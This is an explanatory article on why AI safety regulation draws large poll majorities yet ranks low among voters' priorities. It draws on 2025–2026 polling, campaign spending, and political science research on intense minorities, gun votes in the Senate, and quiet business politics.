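# AI safety as a low-priority voting issue and its effect on what officials say and do

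## Public support for AI rules and the low-salience argument

AI safety rules are laws that require companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do things such as test a model before releasing it, report serious incidents, or wait for government approval. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want such rules, but very few choose a candidate because of them. Several writers have concluded that elected officials can therefore oppose AI safety rules, or stay silent about them, and lose almost no votes, which is known as the low-salience argument. If this is right, a policy can have the support of three-quarters of the public for years and still not become law.

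*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of the 1,002 registered voters Fox News polled in May 2026 called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Support for putting the public interest first varied little by party (83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans) but more by age (66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over). The wording made that answer easy to choose, though, because few people will tell an interviewer that they are against the public interest.

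In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if those rules might mean ceding the lead in AI to China. A majority did, as Swartz reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Even among Republicans, the group most opposed to regulation, supporters outnumbered opponents. In June, likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, according to its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). They also preferred standards to an outright ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%, so the majority wants rules and mostly does not want a halt. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, which is a reason to trust the direction of these polls more than any single number.

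Groups with a stake in the outcome pay for some of this polling. The technology think tank ITIF, in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), accused the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research of slanting an AI survey. But pollsters with no stake in the outcome find majorities on the same side. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported one such poll for the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's research organization NORC. In September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping it under human control.

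The Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote in the November 2026 elections, and AI came last, at 1%. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure in a panel discussion that Mills (2026) covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. But when the firm asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

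### Salience, intensity and issue publics

Issue salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they judge candidates, as distinct from which side of it they take. A voter may want to stop changing the clocks twice a year but never ask where a candidate stands on it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI*, described a Politico survey in which 62% of adults said they would stop if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins inferred that an anti-AI presidential candidate would crush a pro-AI one, which follows only if people vote based on candidates' positions on AI.

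The form of the question also affects how important AI appears. Fox News asked about the urgency of AI regulation by itself. This is an importance rating, which lets a respondent call a dozen issues urgent, whereas in a most-important-problem question respondents name only one. AI tends to drop when pollsters set it beside other issues. Blue Rose Research (2026) placed it 29th of 39, although it had gained more in importance over the year than any other issue.

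Intensity is how strongly a person holds a position, as shown by actions such as voting on it, giving money or contacting an official. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between opinion and action on AI and automation. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, chiefly about the effects on jobs. Among respondents who had read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but about 3% did.

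Some of that drop may be due to the study's set-up, because the polling company let the researchers show the petition link only on the last screen. One of the three petitions was also favorable to AI, so not every signature expressed support for restraint, though only 12% of signers chose that petition. Still, the researchers calculate that the 3% rate, scaled up to the American population, would produce 6.8 million signatures.

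An issue public is the group of people who follow one issue closely and act on it. Anglers who read every change to the catch limits are an example, while most of their neighbors have never heard of the limits. Even a tiny issue public can worry an official if its members vote on the issue and hardly anyone on the other side does.

Latent opinion is a preference that voters do not act on now but might if an opponent or an event made the issue prominent. For example, a town's voters may give no thought to their hospital for decades until somebody proposes to close it. Opinion on AI may be latent in the same way. The Argument, an American magazine, found that 25% of voters thought AI could end humanity, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Its director of political data, Lakshya Jain, argued that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see an effect in their own lives.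 *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a LessWrong post by a volunteer who canvassed for candidates friendly to AI safety, reports that voters would readily discuss even the risk of human extinction. This is weak evidence, because people may just be polite to volunteers on the doorstep, but it is what one would expect if voters had a preference that nobody had asked about.

### Super PACs, preemption and the China argument

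A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Corporations and wealthy people have put large sums through super PACs since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and their investors have put more than $180 million into super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors ahead of the 2026 elections. The center wants tighter limits on such spending and argues that it drowns out the views of ordinary voters. A super PAC can also influence a candidate who expects it to spend money, even if it never does.

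Federal preemption overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. It matters for AI because much of the lawmaking happens in the states, where legislators introduced over 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to *The Coming AI Backlash*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign-policy institute. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, said the order delivered a key industry priority in defiance of voters in both Democratic and Republican states. Polling supports the claim about voters. In the AI Policy Institute survey, only 16% of likely voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI.

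The competitiveness argument is the claim that AI rules would slow American firms and let China take the lead. Testing and approval take time, American law does not bind Chinese developers, and whoever leads in AI stands to gain wealth and military power. Swartz lists President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among the people who have made this argument. CFR also treats public dislike of AI as a strategic risk in itself, because AI is the technology that matters most to American competitiveness, and 46% of voters view it negatively while 26% view it positively.

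In a March 2025 Change Research survey, a majority of voters wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress. Voters also want AI rules, and most choose the rules over the lead when pollsters ask them to pick one.

### The argument in steps

The low-salience argument runs as follows.

1. Majorities favor AI safety rules, and go on favoring them when pollsters mention the cost in speed or in the lead over China.
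2. Few of these people vote, give money or write to officials on that basis.
3. Officials know this. They read polls, they hear from consultants, and they see what their constituents write to them about.
4. An official who opposes AI safety rules, or lets them die quietly, therefore loses few votes, and can follow the industry, security advisers or personal conviction at little electoral cost.

The steps of the low-salience argument show only that officials are free to depart from public opinion on AI rules. A legislator who wants much stricter rules than the public does is as free to do so as one who wants none. Concluding that the rules will be weak requires a further premise about who influences officials when voters are not paying attention.

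*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives perhaps the clearest statement of the low-salience argument. Its authors work for organizations that want more public pressure on AI. They argue that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions determine policy, rather than a popular mandate. Given the strength of the technology lobby and the Trump administration's views, they expect the default result to favor faster development. A LessWrong post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, makes the same point: "Money wins quiet fights but votes can win much louder ones." Trippenbach and colleagues propose raising salience by talking about things closer to people's daily lives than extinction. When they tested messages on 1,063 respondents, the risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize people and existential risk had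 the least.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, accepts much of the diagnosis but gives the opposite advice. *Seductive Salience* argues that once an AI question becomes prominent, its fate depends on prices, unemployment and the national mood, and hardly at all on the merits of the policy. Because rules for the most advanced systems need precision, Leicht wants advocates and industry to settle them while few people are watching and politicians can still compromise. Leicht concedes that this delays the public's say, but answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, after which voters can judge the record. That answer relies on voters judging the record on AI later, even though the plan is to keep them from thinking about it now. Leicht replies that AI will become prominent regardless. That may well be true, but a rule that officials have settled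 by then could be hard to undo.

AI's low priority in polls doesn't necessarily lead officials to inaction, either. Officials can hardly ignore primary voters, who support AI rules more than respondents overall. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found that 71% of primary voters wanted significant government regulation of AI, compared with 57% of all respondents. Polls of all adults may therefore understate the pressure on officials. A close race can also be decided by 1% of voters.

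Officials' silence may also be partly responsible for the low salience of AI, since people cannot easily vote on the issue if candidates do not differ on it. Two months before the election, Winsor (2026) complained in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* that Democrats had done little to turn public anger about AI into a platform, except in part on data centers. In the poll that Labow reported, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Battiston and colleagues offer a reason for the silence, which is that a party that raised the subject could expect to win agreement but little action. In their experiment, a fictitious politician's statement about AI shifted what people wanted from government but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. An optimistic or balanced statement made them about 3 percentage points less willing, and a pessimistic one had no significant effect.

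### Rival explanations

If low salience lets officials ignore majority opinion on AI, they should move toward the majority whenever AI becomes prominent, even if the majority has not grown. They should also yield first on the AI issues that voters already act on. Other explanations for the gap between polls and policy imply different behavior.

Officials may misjudge public opinion. Many are educated and well paid and mix with similar people, whose views differ somewhat from everyone else's. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Respondents picked proposals that put safety first more often than those that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points, but this preference was weaker among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs.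 The experiment did not measure what officials think voters want, so the link to officials' misjudgment is a guess. If this explanation is right, good polling should be enough to change officials' positions, even if voters care no more about the issue than before. It was also getting harder for officials to remain unaware of public opinion by October 2026, when a Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters thought neither Trump nor Congress took those risks seriously.

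Candidates who fear industry money would be more likely to stay silent on AI regulation than to argue about it. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report that Democratic consultants were privately telling candidates in battleground districts to avoid talking about AI regulation, lest technology groups spend heavily against them. The advice came from strategists in three top-tier House races. If fear explains the gap, officials should say the least in close races and speak most freely when they are not running again, and they should speak up more after a super PAC spends heavily and loses. Fear and low salience are hard to separate, because a candidate would worry less about attack ads if the popular position won votes.

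Some officials surely believe the competitiveness argument. They would make it in private as well as in public, and would stick to it after AI became prominent and the position began to lose them votes. They should also support measures against China that hurt American companies, such as limits on exports of AI hardware. An official who cites China to oppose safety rules but never to oppose a chipmaker's sales probably has some other motive. This test is imperfect because export controls are popular. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported them, so a politician could back them without conviction.

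Alternatively, voters may accept the competitiveness argument once they hear it. Support for rules should then shrink when pollsters include the argument in the question, and shrink further where candidates campaign on it. The evidence so far is mostly against this. In the Change Research poll, a majority still supported rules after an explicit warning about China. Battiston and colleagues tested an optimistic statement that promised to keep the country at the cutting edge of technology. It lowered the demand for intervention by just 2.6 percentage points, and a follow-up survey about two months later found no remaining effect. A few paragraphs in a survey can't show what a year of advertising would do, and these paragraphs concerned jobs and growth and did not mention a Chinese lead. But a pessimistic statement in the same experiment raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 points, so officials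 who start a public argument about AI cannot count on winning it.

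## What research on guns and other issues shows about intense minorities

Guns are the standard American example of a majority that does not get its way. In December 2012, a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls afterwards found that 90% of Americans wanted more background checks on gun buyers, but in April 2013 the Senate failed to pass the Manchin-Toomey amendment, which would have strengthened them. President Obama attributed the failure to the other 10%, who he said "stay focused on this one issue during election time." *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, a paper by the economists Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), starts from this episode and reaches a similar conclusion. The Senate's rules also contributed, since 54 of the 100 senators voted for the amendment but it needed 60 votes.

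### Votes gained and lost

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70% favor a rule and 30% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents choose a candidate based on that issue, an official who backs the rule gains 700 votes and loses 1,500. The official has a net loss of 800 votes even though most of the district favors the rule.

The result depends on how much more likely opponents are than supporters to vote on the issue. With 70% in favor, supporters outnumber opponents 7 to 3, so backing the rule loses votes only if opponents are more than two and a third times as likely to vote on it. In the example, they are five times as likely. With 90% in favor, opponents would have to be more than nine times as likely.

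| Share in favor | Supporters who vote on it | Opponents who vote on it | Votes gained by backing the rule | Votes lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 5% | 700 | 1,500 | −800 |
| 70% | 2.5% | 5% | 1,750 | 1,500 | +250 |
| 70% | 1% | 2% | 700 | 600 | +100 |
| 85% | 1% | 5% | 850 | 750 | +100 |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 900 | 1,000 | −100 |

Small changes can reverse the result. In the second row, the supporters' rate rises by only one and a half percentage points, and the official is better off siding with the majority.

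The example leaves out several things. Eight hundred votes can change the result of a race decided by 500 votes, but not one decided by 20,000. Many of the 1,500 opponents may never have been willing to vote for this official. If two-thirds of them always vote for the other party, the official loses only 500 votes and still gains overall, provided the 700 supporters' votes really can be won. Voters also have to find out what the official did, and usually an organization has to tell them.

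Hill (2022), in *Frustrated Majorities*, develops this reasoning into a formal theory of elections. Candidates can be surer of winning the votes of people who care intensely, so they sometimes side with a small intense group against a larger, less interested one. In the chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition*, Hill chooses assumptions that exclude the existing explanations for frustrated majorities, to show that intensity and competition for votes are enough to produce them. This proves that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains any particular defeat. Hill also argues that a frustrated majority need not be a failure of democracy. Goidel, Davis and Gaddie, reviewing the book, guessed that most readers would not be entirely persuaded.

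### Senators' votes as an election approaches

If officials give way to intense minorities because they fear losing votes, they should do so most when an election is near. Bouton and colleagues tested this on the US Senate. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up every two years, so at any given vote about a third of senators are in the last two years of their terms. The researchers compared these senators with their colleagues, and compared individual senators at different points in their terms.

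In their model, a senator has personal views on an issue and also wants to keep the seat. A senator who disagrees with an intense minority follows those views early in the term, when voters have time to forget, and moves toward the minority later. Senators who already agree with the minority, are retiring, or hold safe seats have no reason to change. Throughout the term, a senator can ignore a very small minority and will defer to a very large one.

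The three issues they chose differ in which side has an intense minority. Gun owners who oppose controls are far better organized than people who want controls. On the environment, the intense minority favors regulation, and the people who dislike environmental rules tend to dislike taxes and regulation generally. Abortion has intense minorities of roughly equal strength on both sides.

Democratic senators were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the pro-gun side in the last two years of their terms, and about 10 points more likely when the researchers compared each senator's votes only with that senator's other votes. Republicans, who mostly voted that way already, did not change. On the environment, only Republicans changed, becoming about 2 points more likely to vote for regulation. Neither party changed on abortion. Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator from Iowa, cast 11 votes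 on gun bills in the period the researchers covered. He took the pro-gun side once, in 2008, on the only one of those votes that came shortly before he faced re-election.

Retiring senators did not shift, and neither did those whose last winning margin was in the top tenth. The researchers estimated the size of the pro-gun minority in each state from subscriptions to gun magazines. Democrats shifted in states with a middling number of subscribers, but not in states with very few or very many. It is hard to think of another explanation for all of these patterns. For example, if senators had simply been persuaded by the case for gun rights, the shift would not recur every six years.

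The effect is modest, however. Republican senators were about 42 percentage points more likely than Democrats to vote pro-gun, so party mattered several times as much as the nearness of an election. The researchers took the votes they studied from lists kept by campaigning organizations such as Gun Owners of America. Activists were presumably watching these votes, and senators may shift less on votes that nobody tracks.

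Given these results, AI's low rank in polls does not by itself show that officials are free to do as they like. In Gallup surveys from 2017, fewer than 2% of respondents named guns as the country's most important problem, fewer than 3% the environment and fewer than 0.5% abortion. Other economists had argued that elections can do little to discipline officials on secondary issues like these, because a citizen has only one vote to judge all of an official's positions. Bouton and colleagues reply that single-issue voters ignore the other positions.

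### How often policy matches the majority

Majorities lose on many issues besides guns. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated opinion in each American state on 39 policies, in areas including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. State policy matched what the majority wanted only half the time, about as often as it would by chance.

Yet Lax and Phillips also found that policy responds strongly to opinion. Both findings can be true because a state where 80% of people want a policy may be much more likely to have it than a state where 55% do, even if the average state doesn't act until support reaches 70%.

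Individual legislators' votes match majority opinion somewhat more often. Matsusaka (2025) found that they voted with the majority 66% of the time. A legislature's policies can still match opinion less often than its members' votes do, because many popular proposals never reach a vote.

Salience appears to help majorities get their way. Lax and Phillips found that states were more likely to follow the majority on prominent issues. A later article, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, confirmed the overall deficit with newer data but found some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were also more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was larger, after controlling for past policy. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to salience. Journalists and voters pay attention to issues that politicians are already fighting over, so action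 may cause salience as well as result from it.

If states fail to do what majorities want about half the time, the absence of popular AI safety rules is not very surprising and is weak evidence that anyone captured the process. It is more puzzling given the size of the majorities, because one would expect policy to match lopsided opinion.

### Quiet politics

An intense minority can be made up of company managers rather than voters. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term quiet politics for policymaking on low-salience issues, where organized business tends to prevail. The book examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and break up long-standing arrangements between managers and workers, but the public rarely pays attention to the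 rules. Culpepper compared France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and found that parties and legislatures mostly left the subject alone while organized managers shaped the rules.

Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to their skill at lobbying and to legislators' willingness to defer to people who understand a technical subject, rather than to campaign donations. Culpepper concludes in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that business loses this advantage as the public cares more about an issue, because legislators can no longer leave the details to experts once their constituents are asking about them.

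In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) revisits the theory after a decade of populism. Swiss business groups were united on executive pay but still lost a popular vote on it, as the theory would predict. However, they won a vote on an inheritance tax by persuading the press and the public that the tax would destroy small and medium-sized firms. Business can therefore win in public too, if it has an argument that people accept. Culpepper also notes that large technology companies increasingly lobby for themselves instead of through associations, and that governments can play divided firms off against one another.

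This account depends on officials believing that voters are watching. Culpepper regards the news media as the main way for an issue to move from private negotiations to public attention, and worries that they do this less well when people no longer get the same news. Danish trade unions, as well as businesses, have done well in negotiations that few people follow, so low salience favors whichever organized groups take part.

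### Whether people vote on what they call important

All of this assumes that people who care about an issue are more likely to vote on it, but the survey evidence for that is surprisingly weak. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison examined American election surveys from 1980 to 2008, which asked people where they stood on various issues, where the presidential candidates stood, and how important each issue was to them personally. If importance matters, being closer to a candidate on an issue should affect votes more among people who call the issue important.

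Importance made a statistically significant difference in the expected direction in only 8 of these 48 comparisons. Chance alone would have produced two or three. In 12, the estimate was in the opposite direction. On average, an issue had about 5 percentage points more influence on the vote among people who rated it as more important.

Real candidates differ in many ways at once, and voters sometimes adopt the positions of a candidate they already like, so Leeper and Robison also ran an experiment in December 2016. They asked people for their opinions on several issues and how important each issue was to them. A week later, they showed 743 of these people five pairs of fictional presidential candidates with randomly chosen positions. Again, people who rated an issue as more important did not consistently give more weight to the candidates' positions on it. Importance had practically no effect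 for immigration, a carbon tax and a Pacific trade agreement. The estimates for taxes on the rich and for sending troops against the Islamic State pointed in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. Candidates from the respondent's own party were about 22 points more likely to be chosen.

This is a serious problem for predicting votes from importance ratings, including ratings of AI, but less of a problem for the claim that single-issue voters exist. In the worked example, the opponents who vote on the rule are 1.5% of the electorate, which would be about 11 people in a sample of 743. No survey of that size could detect them, especially among the many others who call an issue "very" important because it sounds important. Leeper and Robison also note that their lists may have left out the issues some respondents cared about most.

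Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020), in *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, agree that self-reports are a poor guide to which issues matter to people. People often name an issue only because they have heard a lot about it. The researchers instead infer importance from people's choices between candidates.

Other researchers find that caring about an issue has some effect. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, surveyed the same people twice and found that party leaders were less able to change people's positions on issues those people considered important. Hill offers evidence from the 2016 presidential election that issue preferences influence votes in much the way the theory of intensity requires. The senators in Bouton and colleagues' study evidently believed that some voters would punish them, and an official who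 believes this will act on it even if the belief is wrong.

### Latent opinion and mistaken officials

R. Douglas Arnold made a different objection in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), arguing that members of Congress think about voters who are not yet paying attention. Before a vote, a legislator considers whether a challenger, a journalist or an interest group could later tell constituents about it, and how those constituents would react. The danger to the legislator is greatest when voters could notice a harm, connect it to government action, and find out how their representative voted. Such a legislator may respect an opinion that nobody is acting on yet.

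Suppose that, in the worked example, a disaster would make 10% of the rule's supporters base their votes on the rule, or 7,000 people instead of 700, while the opponents stay at 1,500. An official who saw more than about a 13% chance of such a disaster before the next election would do better to side with the majority now. Low salience would then leave officials much less free to ignore the majority than the polls imply.

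Arnold's objection is hard to test because when legislators anticipate public anger and avoid an unpopular vote, no scandal follows and the issue stays quiet. Researchers can more easily observe what happens when officials fail to anticipate it. In *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Lee (2026) studied corporate scandals in Europe, South Korea and the United States. They argue that latent opinion turns into pressure for reform when three things coincide. The California Review of Books lists these as anger, information clear enough to show that someone is being harmed, and an opinion the public already held.

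A disaster alone may not be enough. According to the British magazine Prospect, Culpepper and Lee first noticed the importance of scandal when they studied the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial law that followed the 2008 crash. The crash alone had not been enough. Scandals, too, often fail to change policy. Matt Grossmann, who interviewed the two for the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, said that scandals have a mixed record of leading to policy, especially in the United States. An American official might reasonably bet that voters will remain inattentive, or that their anger will pass before the next election.

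Officials can anticipate public opinion only if they know roughly what it is. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked more than 1,800 state legislators and candidates in 2014 what share of people in their districts agreed with various statements, then compared the guesses with a survey of 56,200 Americans. On average, the politicians guessed that 48% of people in their districts supported background checks for all gun sales, when 84% did, and that 39% supported a ban on assault rifles, when 57% did. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were, though Republicans were further off, and the error persisted in very competitive districts.

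Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudge their constituents' opinions because of who contacts them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say that they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. If it is right, an intense minority could win without threatening anybody's seat, because a politician who hears mostly from opponents of a rule may take them for the majority. Broockman and Skovron also cite earlier field experiments, which found that a few dozen calls from constituents or a single poll of the district could change how legislators voted.

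Misperception cannot fully explain the Senate votes, because a Democrat who always overestimated support for gun rights would vote the same way throughout a term, whether or not they were about to retire. Some later research also casts doubt on the idea that officials generally think the public is more conservative than it is. A guest on the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* described a study in which elites mostly assumed that the public agreed with them. If officials judge opinion on AI the same way, those who are enthusiastic or worried about it will overestimate how much the public shares their view.

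### From guns to AI

Guns and AI differ most in who opposes regulation. Gun control has millions of opponents who belong to organizations, follow legislators' votes and live in their districts. Opposition to AI safety rules comes mainly from firms, investors and the political groups they fund. The AI Policy Institute's respondents favored mandatory standards by 78% to 8%. In a district with that split, officials who backed standards would lose more votes than they gained only if opponents were almost ten times as likely as supporters to base their vote on the issue, and nobody has found a bloc of voters that devoted to keeping AI unregulated.

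The environment is therefore a closer parallel to AI safety than guns are, because both issues have a committed group of voters who favor rules and no comparable group against them. As elections approached, environmental voters pulled Republican senators toward regulation, but only by about 2 percentage points, even with Greenpeace and the Sierra Club to organize them. If supporters of AI safety rules became numerous enough to matter in competitive states, they could expect a similar effect, but not a much larger one.

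Money could also put pressure on officials, as gun owners' votes do. Bouton and colleagues set this possibility aside because gun politics involves so little money. Lobbying expenditure on guns was about 2% of what the finance and insurance industry spent. AI companies and investors spend far more, so the gun results can't show how officials respond to them. The official in the worked example loses 1,500 voters whether they oppose the rule or were persuaded by a super PAC's advertisements, which need not mention AI, that the official is soft on crime. But donors have to pay for advertisements again at each election, and the advertisements may fail, whereas committed gun owners vote without that spending.

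The AI industry resembles the managers Culpepper studied more than it resembles gun owners. Those managers had technical knowledge and a direct stake in the rules, and the public was paying little attention. The comparison is imperfect, because AI firms would have little reason to spend so heavily on elections if they could rely on quiet lobbying. They either expect the issue to attract public attention or think legislators are already becoming less deferential to them.

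Arnold's argument applies least well when officials do nothing. A legislator who votes to repeal background checks leaves a record that an opponent can use after the next shooting. If an AI safety bill dies in committee, most legislators never vote on it, and after an accident it would be hard to show that the bill would have prevented the harm. Fear of a future backlash should therefore restrain officials more when they have to vote openly against AI rules, or to block states from passing them, than when they can let a bill expire.

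## How polls ranked AI among voters' concerns in 2025 and 2026

The result in the worked example of 100,000 voters depends on how many people choose a candidate because of one rule. Pollsters' figures for AI in the autumn of 2026 ranged from under 0.5% of voters to 57%. The low figures come from questions that allowed only one answer, and the high ones from questions that asked about one subject at a time. The high figures also mostly concern data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, and none of the figures is about AI safety alone.

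### Questions that allow one answer

In October 2026, the New York Times and its polling partner Siena asked voters an open question about which issue mattered most in deciding their vote. This is the hardest kind of question for an issue to do well on, because voters have to think of it themselves. Fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centers, which ranked joint 19th, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The economy came first with 22%. AI's share was slightly higher in a Times/Siena poll of battleground states, but still under 1%.

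Other pollsters got somewhat higher numbers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, which Hashim and colleagues also reported, 3% of voters picked AI as "the most important problem facing the US today." NBC News found in October that 3% considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, a figure Christian Britschgi discussed in the libertarian magazine Reason. On October 29, TrueDot, a polling firm paid by OpenAI for the work, asked 1,952 registered voters about the most important issue in their vote. Data centers got 3% and ranked 14th of 15 issues (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

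The 1% figure that Cygnal's founder gave after the election belongs in the same group. He called AI the bottom "option," so the firm evidently offered a list, but Mills does not report the question's wording or the sample size.

If 1% of voters in a poll of 1,000 name AI, that is ten people, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Ten people are also too few for a pollster to tell which party they favor or what bothers them about AI.

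Some polls did not offer AI as an answer. In February 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Midterm Issues* (2026) asked 1,061 likely voters to choose among the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change.

Most issues score about as low as AI's 1% to 3%. In a July survey by Echelon Insights for the news site Puck, 2% of voters named AI as the most important issue facing the country, compared with 29% for the cost of living and 17% for political corruption (Puck, 2026). The environment also got 2%, while education, taxes, gun rights, abortion and race relations got 1% each. Legislators spend a great deal of time on all of those issues, some of which have ended careers.

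### Two choices and long rankings

Few respondents to Puck's July survey chose AI as their second concern, behind prices or any other issue. Adding second choices raised AI from 2% to 4%, while the environment rose from 2% to 6%, and jobs and the economy from 9% to 22%. Nine of the fifteen other issues on the list had a higher combined total than AI.

The Argument's 6% comes from a similar question about voters' top two issues. The magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The gap between 4% and 6% could easily come from differences in the other issues each poll listed.

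The Democratic firm Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation whose latest surveys date from March 2026. Gizmodo reported in *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* that AI had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion.

A ranking by importance reveals little about how strongly voters feel. Suppose nearly everyone thinks AI is fairly important, while nine people in ten hardly think about guns and the tenth thinks about little else. AI would rank higher, but legislators would still be more afraid of the voters focused on guns. AI's rank also depends on how finely the pollster divides the other subjects. AI ranks lower on a list with separate entries for gas prices and child care than on one with a single entry for the cost of living.

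### Ratings of one issue at a time

AI's figures rise tenfold when voters can call any number of issues important. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 1,119 adults on October 8–12, 2026, and 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the same survey, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war in Iran. In a Gallup survey of registered voters from October 1–19, 30% rated data center construction as extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 47% gave Iran that rating.

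For almost every issue, more people rate it as very important than choose it as the most important. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) reported in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that 62% of the 3,917 registered voters the Pew Research Center surveyed around the start of October said education was very important to their vote. In Puck's July survey, 1% chose education as the country's most important issue. These figures don't show that Americans are indifferent to schools, or that 62% of them vote on schools. AI's drop from 35% to between 1% and 3% is similar, and if anything smaller.

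Ratings also reflect voters' mood. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Democrats were out of power and keener to vote, which probably led them to call more issues important. Some of AI's 35% may therefore reflect voters' general anger.

The figures are even higher when pollsters don't ask about voting. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 91% of adults considered AI guardrails important, but respondents only had to say whether guardrails mattered, and could agree without giving anything up.

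### What the exit poll asked about

The figure commentators quoted most after the election came from NBC's exit poll. According to Lundry, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress.

Accounts differ on whether the exit poll item read "AI and data centers" or "AI data centers." The first wording would cover chatbots, layoffs and superintelligence as well as buildings. Britschgi, who cites the same exit poll, uses the second. So does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which describes AI data centers as a major factor for over half of voters. NBC and CBS are very likely describing the same survey, since American networks have long pooled their exit polling and both report that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community. Lundry also uses "AI data centers" for the equivalent item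 in the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey.

Voters were most likely rating the importance of data centers, so the 56% probably does not measure how many Americans voted based on AI, let alone AI safety. Even if the form did say "AI and data centers," a voter who cared only about the construction of a nearby data center would have given the same answer as one who feared human extinction.

The AP Voter Poll reached about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). By Lundry's account, about one in four of them called AI data centers crucial, which is close to the 23% in NBC's poll. Since two large surveys agree, this is probably a sound estimate of how many voters will call data centers crucial when asked about them, but not of how many consider them the top issue. When the AP survey asked for the most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters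 named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). The remaining three in ten named immigration, health care, the war or another issue, so most of the people who called data centers crucial must have named something else.

### How 1% and 56% can describe the same electorate

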